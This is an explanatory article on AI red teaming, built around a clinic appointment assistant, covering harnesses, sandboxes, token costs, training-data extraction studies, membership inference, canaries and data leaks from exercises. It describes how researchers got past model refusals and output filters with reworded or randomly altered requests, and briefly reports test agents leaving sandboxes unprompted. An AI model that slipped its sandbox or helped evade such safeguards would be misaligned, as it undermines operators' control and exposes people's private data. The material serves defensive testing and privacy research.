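# Common failures in AI red teaming exercises: data leakage, denial of service and operational cost

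## What is an AI red teaming exercise, and what can go wrong in one?

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, uses the same wording and lists harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse as examples of such flaws.

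The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers later borrowed it from that field. Red teaming reached a wider public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. One challenge was to make a model reveal a fake credit card number.

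### What red teams look for

The DEF CON contestants attacked by typing prompts, and CSET objected to treating prompting as all of red teaming. Prompting mostly tests safety, meaning protection from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Security, meaning defence against people who want to steal or break something, needs other tests too, because a thief can copy the model or reach data through a connected plugin.

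In January 2025 Microsoft's red team described its work on 100 generative AI products. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites that account as an example of red teaming for psychosocial harms, such as content that damages a user's mental health. The team also dealt with security risks from image and audio inputs, which give an attacker more ways in, and from agents, which are models that act through software tools. An agent has more privileges than a chatbot, so a successful attack on it does more damage. As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team wrote software to automate part of the work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) concludes from the same account that automation widens coverage and that human oversight remains indispensable.

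Agents also show most clearly why safety and security testing overlap. Someone who persuades a model to ignore its instructions may get an offensive paragraph, which is a safety problem. If the model can send email, the same trick may get them a confidential file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes harmful text from harmful action, and notes that an agent can reply politely while it passes data to an outsider through a tool. A tester who reads only the replies would miss the leak.

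### Penetration tests and benchmarks

A conventional penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. It tends to find isolated mistakes, such as a wrong access setting, that a programmer can often fix with a small change. Sinha and colleagues argue that flaws in AI models are harder to predict and explain, and that many have no known fix. An attack on a model may also fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software security project, therefore asks testers to run each test several times and report how often the attack worked. It also recommends doing both conventional penetration testing and AI red teaming, since an AI application includes ordinary software around its model.

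AI red teamers and cybersecurity red teamers have mostly worked apart. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on its older cybersecurity counterpart. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the cybersecurity papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the system's owner agree in writing on the rules of engagement: what testers may touch, how and when they may do it, and who can stop them. Some teams may have had such an agreement without reporting it. Teams without one could still find flaws, but they had fewer safeguards against attacking the wrong system.

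A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers put to every model in the same form. One example in Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the UK communications regulator, has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teamers instead write prompts for the particular system they are testing and change their approach when they see signs of a weakness. Scores from two exercises that used different attacks therefore can't be sensibly ranked. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava and colleagues warn that it varies from session to session and means little if the prompts do not suit the product, as when a tester asks a bank's chatbot about things other than banking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that the more automated forms of red teaming blur into benchmarking.

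### The parts of an exercise

Suppose a medical clinic plans to put an appointment assistant on its website. Patients will log in and ask, in ordinary language, to book, move or cancel a visit. The assistant's software will look up the patient's record and send it, along with the patient's message, to a language model that the clinic rents from a supplier. The model will write the reply and be able to operate the booking system. The clinic hires a red team before launch.

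The target is the model or application the exercise is meant to test. The clinic can have the team attack the rented model alone or the whole assistant. Majumdar and colleagues complain that too many exercises stop at the model. The clinic's worst fault could easily be in the step that fetches records. OWASP AI Exchange advises testing that step directly, with the login details of different users. If it returns a record the user has no right to see, the assistant has failed, even if the model then declines to repeat the contents. The same guide recommends testing with the models, permissions and settings that the live system uses. This makes the results more realistic, but it also brings the test closer to real patients.

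The harness is the software that sends attacks to the target, runs any tools and records the results. Microsoft's documentation for PyRIT, the open-source harness that its red team built, lists the usual components. Datasets hold the prompts, and an attack module carries out a strategy over a single message or a long conversation. Converters rewrite prompts, for instance by translating them or rephrasing them in 100 different ways. A scoring engine checks whether the attack worked, and a memory stores the conversation. A converter that produces 100 versions of a prompt can also produce 100 requests, so a short list of ideas can turn into heavy traffic. *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets testers set how many requests run in parallel, so they can stay under a supplier's limits and avoid overloading their own machines.

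When a test involves an agent that runs code or uses tools, the agent should do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the test from affecting anything outside it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the harness sits outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. The institute grades isolation on three scales: which tools the model can use, how well the host computer withstands an escape, and how much of the network the model can reach. It is currently most concerned about agents damaging infrastructure by accident. For the clinic, a sandbox would be a copy of the booking system with invented patients and no connection to the real one.

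The attackers can be people, scripts or AI agents, and most sizable exercises use a mix. People are good at noticing when an odd reply is worth pursuing. Scripts can repeat known attacks with little effort. AI agents can do some of both. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), for example, describes a system in which agents handle the technical work and the human operator chooses the strategy. A run is one complete attempt at a test task, from first prompt to final result, and an agent may take many steps during it. Nobody approves each step in advance unless the team arranges for it.

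Because there can be thousands of replies to read, teams often use another model, called a judge model, to score the target's replies automatically. The judge can flag a harmless reply as a leak, which wastes a reviewer's time, or pass a real leak as harmless, which is worse because no one will look at it again. A sensible check is to have people re-read a sample that includes replies the judge passed, although Ofcom notes that human reviewers, particularly inexperienced ones, also misjudge outputs.

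The logs record the prompts, replies, tool calls and scores. Nobody can reproduce a result without them. They also contain a copy of any private information that the target output.

The exercise ends with a report, which OWASP AI Exchange says should include steps to reproduce each result, the rate at which it occurred, and an explicit list of what the team did not test. Sinha and colleagues propose that the red team demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for how serious it is, and that the two sides work out the remedy together.

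### Tokens and billing

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Most suppliers charge by the token, with a higher price for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text sent to it). *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna...* (Willison, September 2026) lists OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20. Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November at $8 and $40, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

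A single message to the clinic's assistant might use 3,000 input tokens, most of them instructions and the patient's record, and 200 output tokens. On Opus 5.5, that costs 1.6 cents. Later messages in a conversation cost more, because the software normally resends the earlier exchanges with each new message. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, ten messages use 52,500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, which cost 25 cents. The same conversation costs about 0.6 cents on GPT-6 Luna and 50 cents on Fable 5.2.

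Suppliers reduce this cost by discounting repeated text. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 5% of the normal input price for text that it still holds in a temporary store. But the target is seldom the only model in the exercise. If an AI agent writes the attacks and a judge model grades the replies, each conversation uses tokens on three models.

### Findings and accidents

Private data can leak, a system can become too slow or unavailable for its legitimate users (denial of service), and costs can run out of control. Any of these can be a failure of the target, which is the kind of finding the clinic pays for. It can also be a failure of the exercise itself, an accident that wastes the test or harms someone who had not agreed to bear that risk.

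| Problem | Finding: the target fails | Accident: the exercise fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | A chatbot gives one customer another customer's address | Testers leave logs with personal data on an open server |
| Denial of service | A few very long requests freeze a service for everyone | A test script overloads a live service |
| Cost | An attacker runs up the owner's bill while the service stays available | The budget runs out before the planned tests are complete |

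Some of these accidents have an official US name, "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines this as an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a tester's prompt tricks the clinic's assistant into emailing a record, the result is a finding, not a control incident, because an attacker directed the action. If an attacking agent leaves its sandbox unprompted and enters a stranger's system, as test agents did in 2026, that is both a control incident and an accident. A person who types the wrong address into the harness causes an accident but not a control incident, because no agent misbehaved.

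At the clinic, a data leak might begin when a tester logs in as one patient and persuades the assistant to read out another patient's appointment. If both patients are invented, this is only a finding. But if the team connected the test to the live database, it is also an accident, because a real person's appointment is now in the harness's logs and perhaps on the servers of the company that supplies the judge model. The clinic then has to fix the assistant and deal with a disclosure of medical information.

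A tester might find a denial of service weakness, such as one broad question that makes the assistant fetch so many records that other patients wait minutes for a reply. The test could also cause a denial of service by accident, if the harness sends hundreds of conversations at once on a Monday morning while patients are trying to book. Testing a separate copy of the assistant does not fully prevent this. If the copy and the live assistant share an account with the model's supplier, and the supplier limits requests per account, the test can use up the live assistant's allowance.

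The team may also find that costs are uncapped, so any logged-in user can keep the assistant writing long replies all night and the clinic first learns of the attack from its invoice. The exercise itself can also go wrong. An attacking agent may repeat one failing approach until it has used up the test budget, before anyone has examined the step that fetches records. If the report then lists only the flaws the team found, the clinic's managers could take the absence of reported leaks as good news, even though nobody tested for them.

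## How does a model leak its training data, and how do testers measure it?

When the clinic's assistant reads out a stranger's phone number, it may have just fetched the number from the booking system, or the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Language models store some of their training text in their parameters, the values that training adjusts, and can reproduce it word for word. Researchers call this storage memorisation, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the stored text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes the two because a model can memorise text that no tester manages to extract. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that NIST's taxonomy lists attacks that exploit memorisation among privacy attacks.

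### Why models memorise

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model could do this perfectly by memorising everything. Large models fall far short of that, but they can memorise a few passages even when their average error is only slightly lower on training text than on unseen text. For GPT-2, the OpenAI model studied in the paper, the error was only about 10% lower. Many researchers took such small gaps to mean that large models hardly memorised at all.

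*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Each relationship is log-linear, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount to the share of text the model reproduces.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, compared memorization across different sizes of the open model Pythia. They gave each version the start of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of office mail that Pythia had trained on. The version with 1 billion parameters completed 0.76% of the passages exactly, the 2.8-billion version 1.3%, and the 12-billion version 3.07%.

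Repetition matters most to an organisation that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of its own data, as the clinic might do with old patient messages. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that extraction rises sharply once a text occurs often enough, but that the number of copies needed varies between models and between training runs. The clinic therefore couldn't look up a safe number. A text can also leak when only one document contains it. GPT-2 reproduced names, phone numbers and random identifiers that each occurred in a single document, although a string can occur many times within one document.

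Newer models still memorise training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

### What testers can measure

In the usual test, the tester takes 100 tokens of training text, sends the model the first 50 (the prefix), and counts a success if the model outputs the other 50 exactly. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. The test takes little compute, but the tester needs a copy of the training data, and the result is narrow. At the clinic, it would show only whether someone who already has the first half of a patient's letter could get the second half.

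An outside attacker usually has no prefix, so they have to find prompts that make the model emit training text and then recognise that text in the output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, tried this on nine open models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output belonged to sequences of at least 50 tokens that occurred word for word in the training data. Earlier researchers had used the same attack but reported far fewer successes, mainly because they had no quick way to check the output against the training set.

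In membership inference, the tester already has a complete record and tests whether it was in the training data. The answer reveals no text, but it can still be private. If a developer trained a model only on letters to patients with HIV, knowing that someone's letter was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

### The chance of a leak over many attempts

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Suppose that one sample reproduces a certain text with probability q. It fails to do so with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore:

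1 − (1 − q)^n

If the probability q that one sample reproduces the text is 0.001, a tester who samples once will almost certainly not see it. The chance of seeing it at least once is 50% after 693 samples and 95% after 2,995. The number of samples needed for any target probability p is log(1 − p) divided by log(1 − q), rounded up. Each value of q applies only to one text, prompt, model and set of sampling settings, so a better prompt can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

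An attacker may need only one success. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a credit card number, which a thief can check by other means. Yet most published extraction rates come from a single attempt with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. In another example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row and then ranked it second, so greedy decoding took the wrong token and never got back to the original text. Ordinary sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt.

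The greedy test found that 1.3% of the Enron passages could be extracted from Pythia 2.8B, while a very large number of samples could extract 9.04%. The greedy figure can also be too high for an attacker with few attempts. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, an attacker needs more than 17 samples per passage to match the greedy rate. Greedy testing also ranked Pythia 1B as leakier than GPT-Neo 1.3B, although Pythia 1B leaked less at every number of samples.

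A tester who can see the probability of each token can calculate q in one pass through the text, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, instead of sampling thousands of times. Suppliers of closed models often hide these probabilities, and then the tester has to generate the samples. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a privacy auditing tool, calls this extremely expensive because every record needs its own set of samples.

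Suppose the clinic wants to check 1,000 records with 2,995 samples each, and each sample uses 50 input tokens and 50 output tokens. The test would use about 150 million input tokens and as many output tokens. At September 2026 prices, that costs about $3,600 on Claude Opus 5.5 and $90 on GPT-6 Luna. The test would still miss most texts with a q well below 0.001.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

To attack GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues generated three sets of 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They generated one set without a prompt, another with extra randomness at the start of each sample, and the third from snippets of web text. To find memorised passages, they looked for text to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability, but this was often a repeated phrase or a standard software licence. So they also looked for text that GPT-2 predicted much better than a smaller model did, or that it predicted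 well even though an ordinary file-compression program could not shrink it much.

The researchers ranked each of the three sets in six ways and picked 100 samples from each of the 18 rankings. They searched the web for these 1,800 candidates by hand, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. The checks confirmed 604 memorised passages, including 67 of the 100 candidates in the best ranking. Of the 604, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 16 gave a private person's contact details. Labour was the main cost. Nasr and colleagues later put the verified yield at about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data and said the slow manual checks had prevented a better estimate.

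ChatGPT looked much safer in 2023 because its developers had trained it to hold conversations, so it would normally answer a fragment of text instead of continuing it. Nasr and colleagues first generated 50 million tokens, and only 0.02% belonged to text they could find on the web. They then discovered a type of prompt that made the model write as if it had no conversational training. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

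OpenAI had not published the training data, so the team built a substitute from nine terabytes of public web text and counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Building the index and running all of the paper's searches took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores, which the $200 does not include. Of 15,000 outputs the team checked for personal data, 16.9% contained memorised details of real people. The attack worked only on that model. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. A red team that stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the model was some 50 times more private than its predecessors, when it had measured the model's tendency not to continue a text.

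### Whole books from production models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether commercial safeguards had closed this gap. In August and September 2025, the team tried to extract thirteen books from four models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more until it refused, it reached the end or the budget ran out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter book, that took 258 versions on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1.

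The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These results are for the same Harry Potter book, and the costs cover the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
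| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 821 words |

The negative control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue even its opening, as expected if the procedure detects memorisation.

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorised, because each row is a single run with settings that the team tuned for that model. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it produced more text when the team started again from each later chapter and retried after refusals. Most of the other books yielded 10% or less. The figures are also a poor guide to how easily a model would leak a patient's letter, because a bestseller may occur in the training data many times, in full and in quotations, while the letter may occur once.

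### Post-training data

After training a model on a large general collection of text, developers begin post-training, in which they train it further on smaller, carefully chosen sets, such as example conversations and maths problems with answers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can leak this data too.

The researchers worked with OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. Their prompt contained only the markers that come before a user's message. Developers normally introduce these markers in post-training, so the model tends to follow them with the kind of text it saw at that stage. The researchers generated a million samples and used an embedding model to find the nearest match to each in the post-training data. An embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar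 lists.

Comparing the texts character by character would have missed an estimated nine-tenths or more of the matches. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with the same solution but different wrong answers. The original and the reproduction scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning and 0.699 for similarity of characters, where 0.9 is a common threshold for memorisation.

The team chose their threshold of 0.95 by reading examples. Since maths exercises often follow a template, a close paraphrase is weaker evidence of memorisation than 50 identical tokens. But the extracted material was useful for training. A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on about 930,000 extracted examples came close to one trained on the originals on most of eight benchmarks, though its score for following instructions fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

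Similarity of meaning is the right measure for a developer whose training data is a trade secret, but it can mislead when the data is personal, because a phone number with two wrong digits is someone else's number. The attack also depends on control over the markers, which users of closed models don't normally have.

### How testers get the score wrong

A capable chatbot will repeat almost any sentence on request. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen, and the model repeated both sets equally well. Testers wouldn't count this as extraction, but a prompt can supply the answer in less obvious ways. If a tester asks the clinic's assistant to confirm that Maria Lopez of 14 Hill Street has an appointment, a reply that includes the address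 only repeats what the tester typed.

Widely quoted or predictable text causes a similar error. An earlier study searched for short prompts that made a model produce a given sentence, and treated finding one as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues repeated this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and found such a prompt. They also found one for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, which the model couldn't have memorised because it was trained years earlier. The model may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

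Short matches are unreliable for the same reason. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and asked for the next 10. The model reproduced all 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages. On passages from entries written after its training ended, the rate was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could have been ordinary prediction. When the researchers required 50 matching tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the later ones, and the only match among the later ones was text that was in fact in the training data.

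Testers need a different check for invented personal details. A model can easily make up a plausible name and phone number, and testers can't use a judge model to check whether they belong to anyone unless it has the real records. Nasr and colleagues looked up what seemed to be personal data in ChatGPT's output and found real details in 85.8% of the outputs that contained such data. The details in the rest may have been invented, or may have come from pages missing from the team's web collection. An invented phone number can belong to somebody by chance, so the tester should check that the training records pair the name with the number, not just that the number exists. The tester should also keep both out of the ordinary logs.

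Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete passages they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that many supposedly unseen passages have near-copies in the training data, and the model may have memorised those. They add that a tester can measure how often the model completes unseen text, then claim memorisation only for results well above that level.

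In this test, the tester chooses passages that they suspect the model memorised, and N controls from the same kind of source that it can't have seen, such as newer articles by the same publisher. The tester gives every passage a score, normally the probability that the model produces it from the same type of prompt. For each suspect passage, the tester counts the controls that score at least as high, adds one, and divides by N + 1. With 199 controls, of which one scores at least as high, the result is 2/200, or 1%. A tester who claims memorisation only at 1% or below will wrongly flag at most 1% of unseen passages as memorised on average, provided that the controls are comparable. Reaching 1% requires at least 99 controls. Copying from the prompt raises the scores of the controls as well, so it no longer produces false claims.

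Hayes and colleagues had made a less formal comparison. They found that 4.4% of the Enron passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples, against 0.3% of passages from emails that were not in Pythia's training data. Those emails came from a spam-filtering dataset, so they were only a loose match for the Enron emails, but the difference is large.

A model may have memorised text that no attacker could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, based on a comparison with a newer book by the same author, but only 12.3% was likely to come out within 100,000 samples. Some of the remaining passages were so unlikely to appear that extracting them at a thousand queries a second would take several times the age of the universe. The clinic should care most about what an attacker can extract on a realistic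 budget, though a better prompt can make more of the memorised text extractable.

### The Whack-a-Mole dispute

Cooper's September 2026 critique of the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* covers many of these errors. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned commercial models on novels, gave them detailed summaries of passages from other books, and asked them to write out the passages. It reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

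Cooper objects that this figure counts any match of five words, although the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. The summaries can supply names, events and phrases that the model then appears to remember. The authors removed matches that copied five words in a row from the prompt, but a model could still rebuild a sentence from words scattered through it. Of the 243 combinations of book and model, 24 had coverage of 20–51% even though no attempt at a passage matched more than 20 consecutive words of that passage.

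The paper also doesn't test the procedure on books published after the models' training. As a check, it does fine-tune GPT-4o on synthetic stories, and it describes the result as almost no extraction, but by its own measure the extracted text still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. It also omits the cost, which Cooper estimates at more than $11,000 for GPT-4o alone.

Cooper accepts that the same paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and considers it plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a lot of memorised text. Cooper also has a stake in the argument, having co-authored competing measures, including the one in the study of production models. Still, the objections about match length and missing controls are convincing because they follow from the definition of the measure, so the 85–90% figure is not usable evidence of how much the models memorised.

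### Does membership inference work on large models?

Membership inference methods usually rely on a model predicting its training text better than other text. On large models, the difference is often too small to be useful. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods by how often each gives a random training passage a higher score than a random unseen one. On a deliberately difficult set of Wikipedia passages, four standard methods achieved between 44.5% and 50.6%, while guessing would achieve 50%.

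Yin and colleagues argue that the model contains the information but these methods fail to extract it. They train a copy of the model to reconstruct the passages, expecting it to relearn familiar text more easily. This raised the score on the difficult set to 60.6%. The score reached 78.4% on a set of books and 98.4% on text that one model had learned from another.

The higher scores call for caution because the unseen passages in the book test came from newer books, so a method could gain points by recognising newer writing. On the difficult Wikipedia set, which was designed to reduce such differences in date, even the best method was wrong about four times in ten. The approach also requires the model's parameters, which the clinic wouldn't have for a rented model.

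The GPT-2 study could use membership inference to find hundreds of memorised passages because its researchers could pick the few most suspicious samples out of hundreds of thousands. Deciding whether one particular patient's letter was in the training data is much harder, because that letter may have left hardly any trace. A red team can use these scores to choose what to examine next, but should not rely on one to tell a patient whether their record was in the training data.

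### Tracing a leak to its source

A canary is a unique invented string placed in data so that its later appearance proves a leak. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) describes its original use, in which researchers add canaries to the training data and then try to extract them. They can also rank the true canary against other strings of the same form by the probability the model assigns to each. If the canary is a random six-digit number, an attacker guessing at random would need about 500,000 guesses on average. If the true number ranks tenth among the million possibilities, an attacker who guesses in order of probability finds it in ten.

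Canaries can also show where a leak came from. An application like the clinic's assistant can expose text from several data stores, and a leaked phone number looks the same whichever store it came from. The red team can put a different canary in each store to tell them apart.

| Store | Canary | What it means if the canary appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | An invented patient's phone number, added before training | The model memorised training text |
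| Documents that the software retrieves | A different number, in an invented record that the test account has no right to see | The software fetched a record without checking access rights |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) | A random reference code | The model disclosed its instructions |
| Another user's session | An invented detail that a second test account types into its own conversation | The software mixed up two users' data |

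The strings must be impossible to guess, and no tester should type one into the conversation under attack. The team should search the tool calls as well as the replies for them. Inventing a few extra strings without placing them anywhere also helps, because if the scoring software reports one of those, the error is in the software.

Canaries in fine-tuning data take more planning. Because repetition has a strong effect, the team could insert one string once, another 10 times and a third 100 times, then train a test copy of the model on all three. Switching off retrieval before the test rules it out as the source of a leaked string. The team should use new strings in every exercise, because if the clinic later trains on saved conversations, an old session canary could become training data and lead testers to the wrong fault.

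The clinic can't add a canary to data that its supplier used years ago, but it can sometimes use dates to tell whether leaked information came from training data. If the assistant reveals an appointment that a patient made last Tuesday, and nobody has trained the model since, the appointment did not come from its training data.

### Defences

Deduplication removes repeated text before training. It makes sense where accidental copies have piled up, such as an email that appears again in every reply. Carlini and colleagues recommend it but warn that it can't stop every attack. OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from the training data of GPT-2, the model they attacked. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia, each with and without deduplicated training data, and found that deduplication didn't reduce overall leakage at either size. Memorised text made up 0.45% of the output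 of the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter version and 0.58% of the output of the deduplicated version. At 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 0.55% and 0.60%. These totals don't show whether deduplication protected the passages that had been repeated. Deduplication also can't protect text that occurs only once, such as a patient's letter.

Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any single record can change the finished model. Typically, the developer caps each record's influence and adds random noise. The formal guarantee is that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. If ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7, and smaller values of ε give stronger protection.

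This is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee, and the guarantee covers text that occurs once. Carlini and colleagues note that the method slows training and usually makes the model less accurate, and that developers had not used it for GPT-2 or GPT-3. It is easier to justify for fine-tuning on a small, sensitive set, and researchers have adapted it for that purpose. The clinic would have to decide what counts as a record. If the guarantee covers one message at a time, a patient who sent 40 messages has much weaker protection than it appears.

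The clinic could also remove names, addresses and identification numbers before fine-tuning. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* notes that this reduces leakage but may not end it. The removal software looks for set categories of information, but a patient may still be recognisable from an unusual illness and the name of their village.

Output filters check a reply before the user sees it. They suit a rented model because they need no access to its training, and they can catch text from any store. But they leave the memorised text in place, and a determined user may find a way around them. In the book experiments, Ahmed and colleagues changed the settings and wording to get past a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro that blocked copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and then complied with the same request later. Filters work best on data with a fixed pattern,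 such as card numbers. A filter that looks for exact matches fails if the model changes the format or style of the text, so the red team should include translated and reformatted replies in its tests.

Limiting the number of queries slows extraction. If q is 0.001 and a user can send 100 prompts a day, the chance of a leak is about 9.5% on the first day and 50% by the seventh. An attacker with ten accounts would reach 50% on the first day, so the clinic should also watch for many accounts sending similar prompts.

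## How can the exercise itself leak data?

A red team that tests for leaks also handles private data, and it copies that data to places the owner may not think to check. If the clinic's assistant reveals a real patient's appointment during a test, the reply goes into the harness's log and to the judge model's supplier. That night a backup copies the log. The tester then pastes the reply into the report and emails it to six managers. Even if the clinic fixes the assistant the next morning, ten copies of the appointment may remain outside its booking system.

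An exercise also produces new secrets, such as the keys that pay for the models, the unpublished results and the test questions.

### Real records in the test system

Data can leak before anyone sends a prompt. The quickest way to build a realistic test system is to copy the live database, but the copy tends to get less protection than the original. More people know the password, nobody reviews who has logged in, and the machine may keep running for months after the exercise. Removing names is a weak safeguard, because a date of birth, a postcode and an appointment time are often enough to identify someone.

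Synthetic (invented) records avoid this. They need the features that cause leaks in real records, such as two patients with the same name or a mother who manages her son's bookings. The team should write them from the database's structure. A model trained on the real records could also generate them, but it might reproduce real data it had memorised.

Contact details need particular care, because a reminder that the assistant sends to an invented patient will reach a stranger if the phone number is real. To avoid this, the team can use phone numbers that several countries reserve for fiction, and the internet domain example.com, which is reserved for a similar purpose. The team can also put a canary in each invented record, so that it can recognise the record wherever it turns up.

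Some faults occur only in real data, such as two patients' files that were merged by an old software upgrade. The clinic could use the records of a few volunteers to look for these faults. Before the first run, someone should also search the test system for several real patients, because any match means it still contains live data.

### Replies sent to a judge model

When testers use a judge model run by another company to score a reply, they usually send that company the whole conversation. The request may also include the record that the software fetched, so the company can receive more patient data than the tester saw. Suppliers of these models often keep requests for a while to check for misuse. A conversation in which someone tries to steal medical data looks like misuse, so one of the supplier's staff may read it.

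The harness can replace personal details with labels before it sends anything to the judge. If a reply to patient A contains the label "phone number of patient B", the judge can still tell that the assistant leaked patient B's data. If the team uses invented records, it has a complete list of strings to look for, so an ordinary text search can score many replies without a judge.

Redaction software may miss a phone number that the target spelled out in words, or an address that it translated. The team can send doubtful replies to a judge model on its own machine. Some suppliers of hosted judge models offer zero data retention, which means they don't keep the requests or the judge's answers. The data is then exposed for less time, but it still leaves the clinic.

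### Evidence in logs and reports

Testers tend to save everything because they can't know in advance which details will matter. But reproducing a leak mostly requires the prompt, the settings, the test account and the reference number of the leaked record. It rarely requires the personal details in that record, such as a patient's diagnosis. The test harness should mask personal details before it writes anything to disk, because masking a log later leaves the original in any backups already made.

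The team may still have to prove that a leaked phone number was real. It can store a keyed hash, a short code that software calculates from the number and a secret key, and that nobody can directly convert back. If only the clinic and the harness's masking software hold the key, the clinic can check the code against its own records, but someone who steals only the log can't recover the number. A hash without a key is too weak because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a thief with one graphics card could hash them all within minutes and see which one matches.

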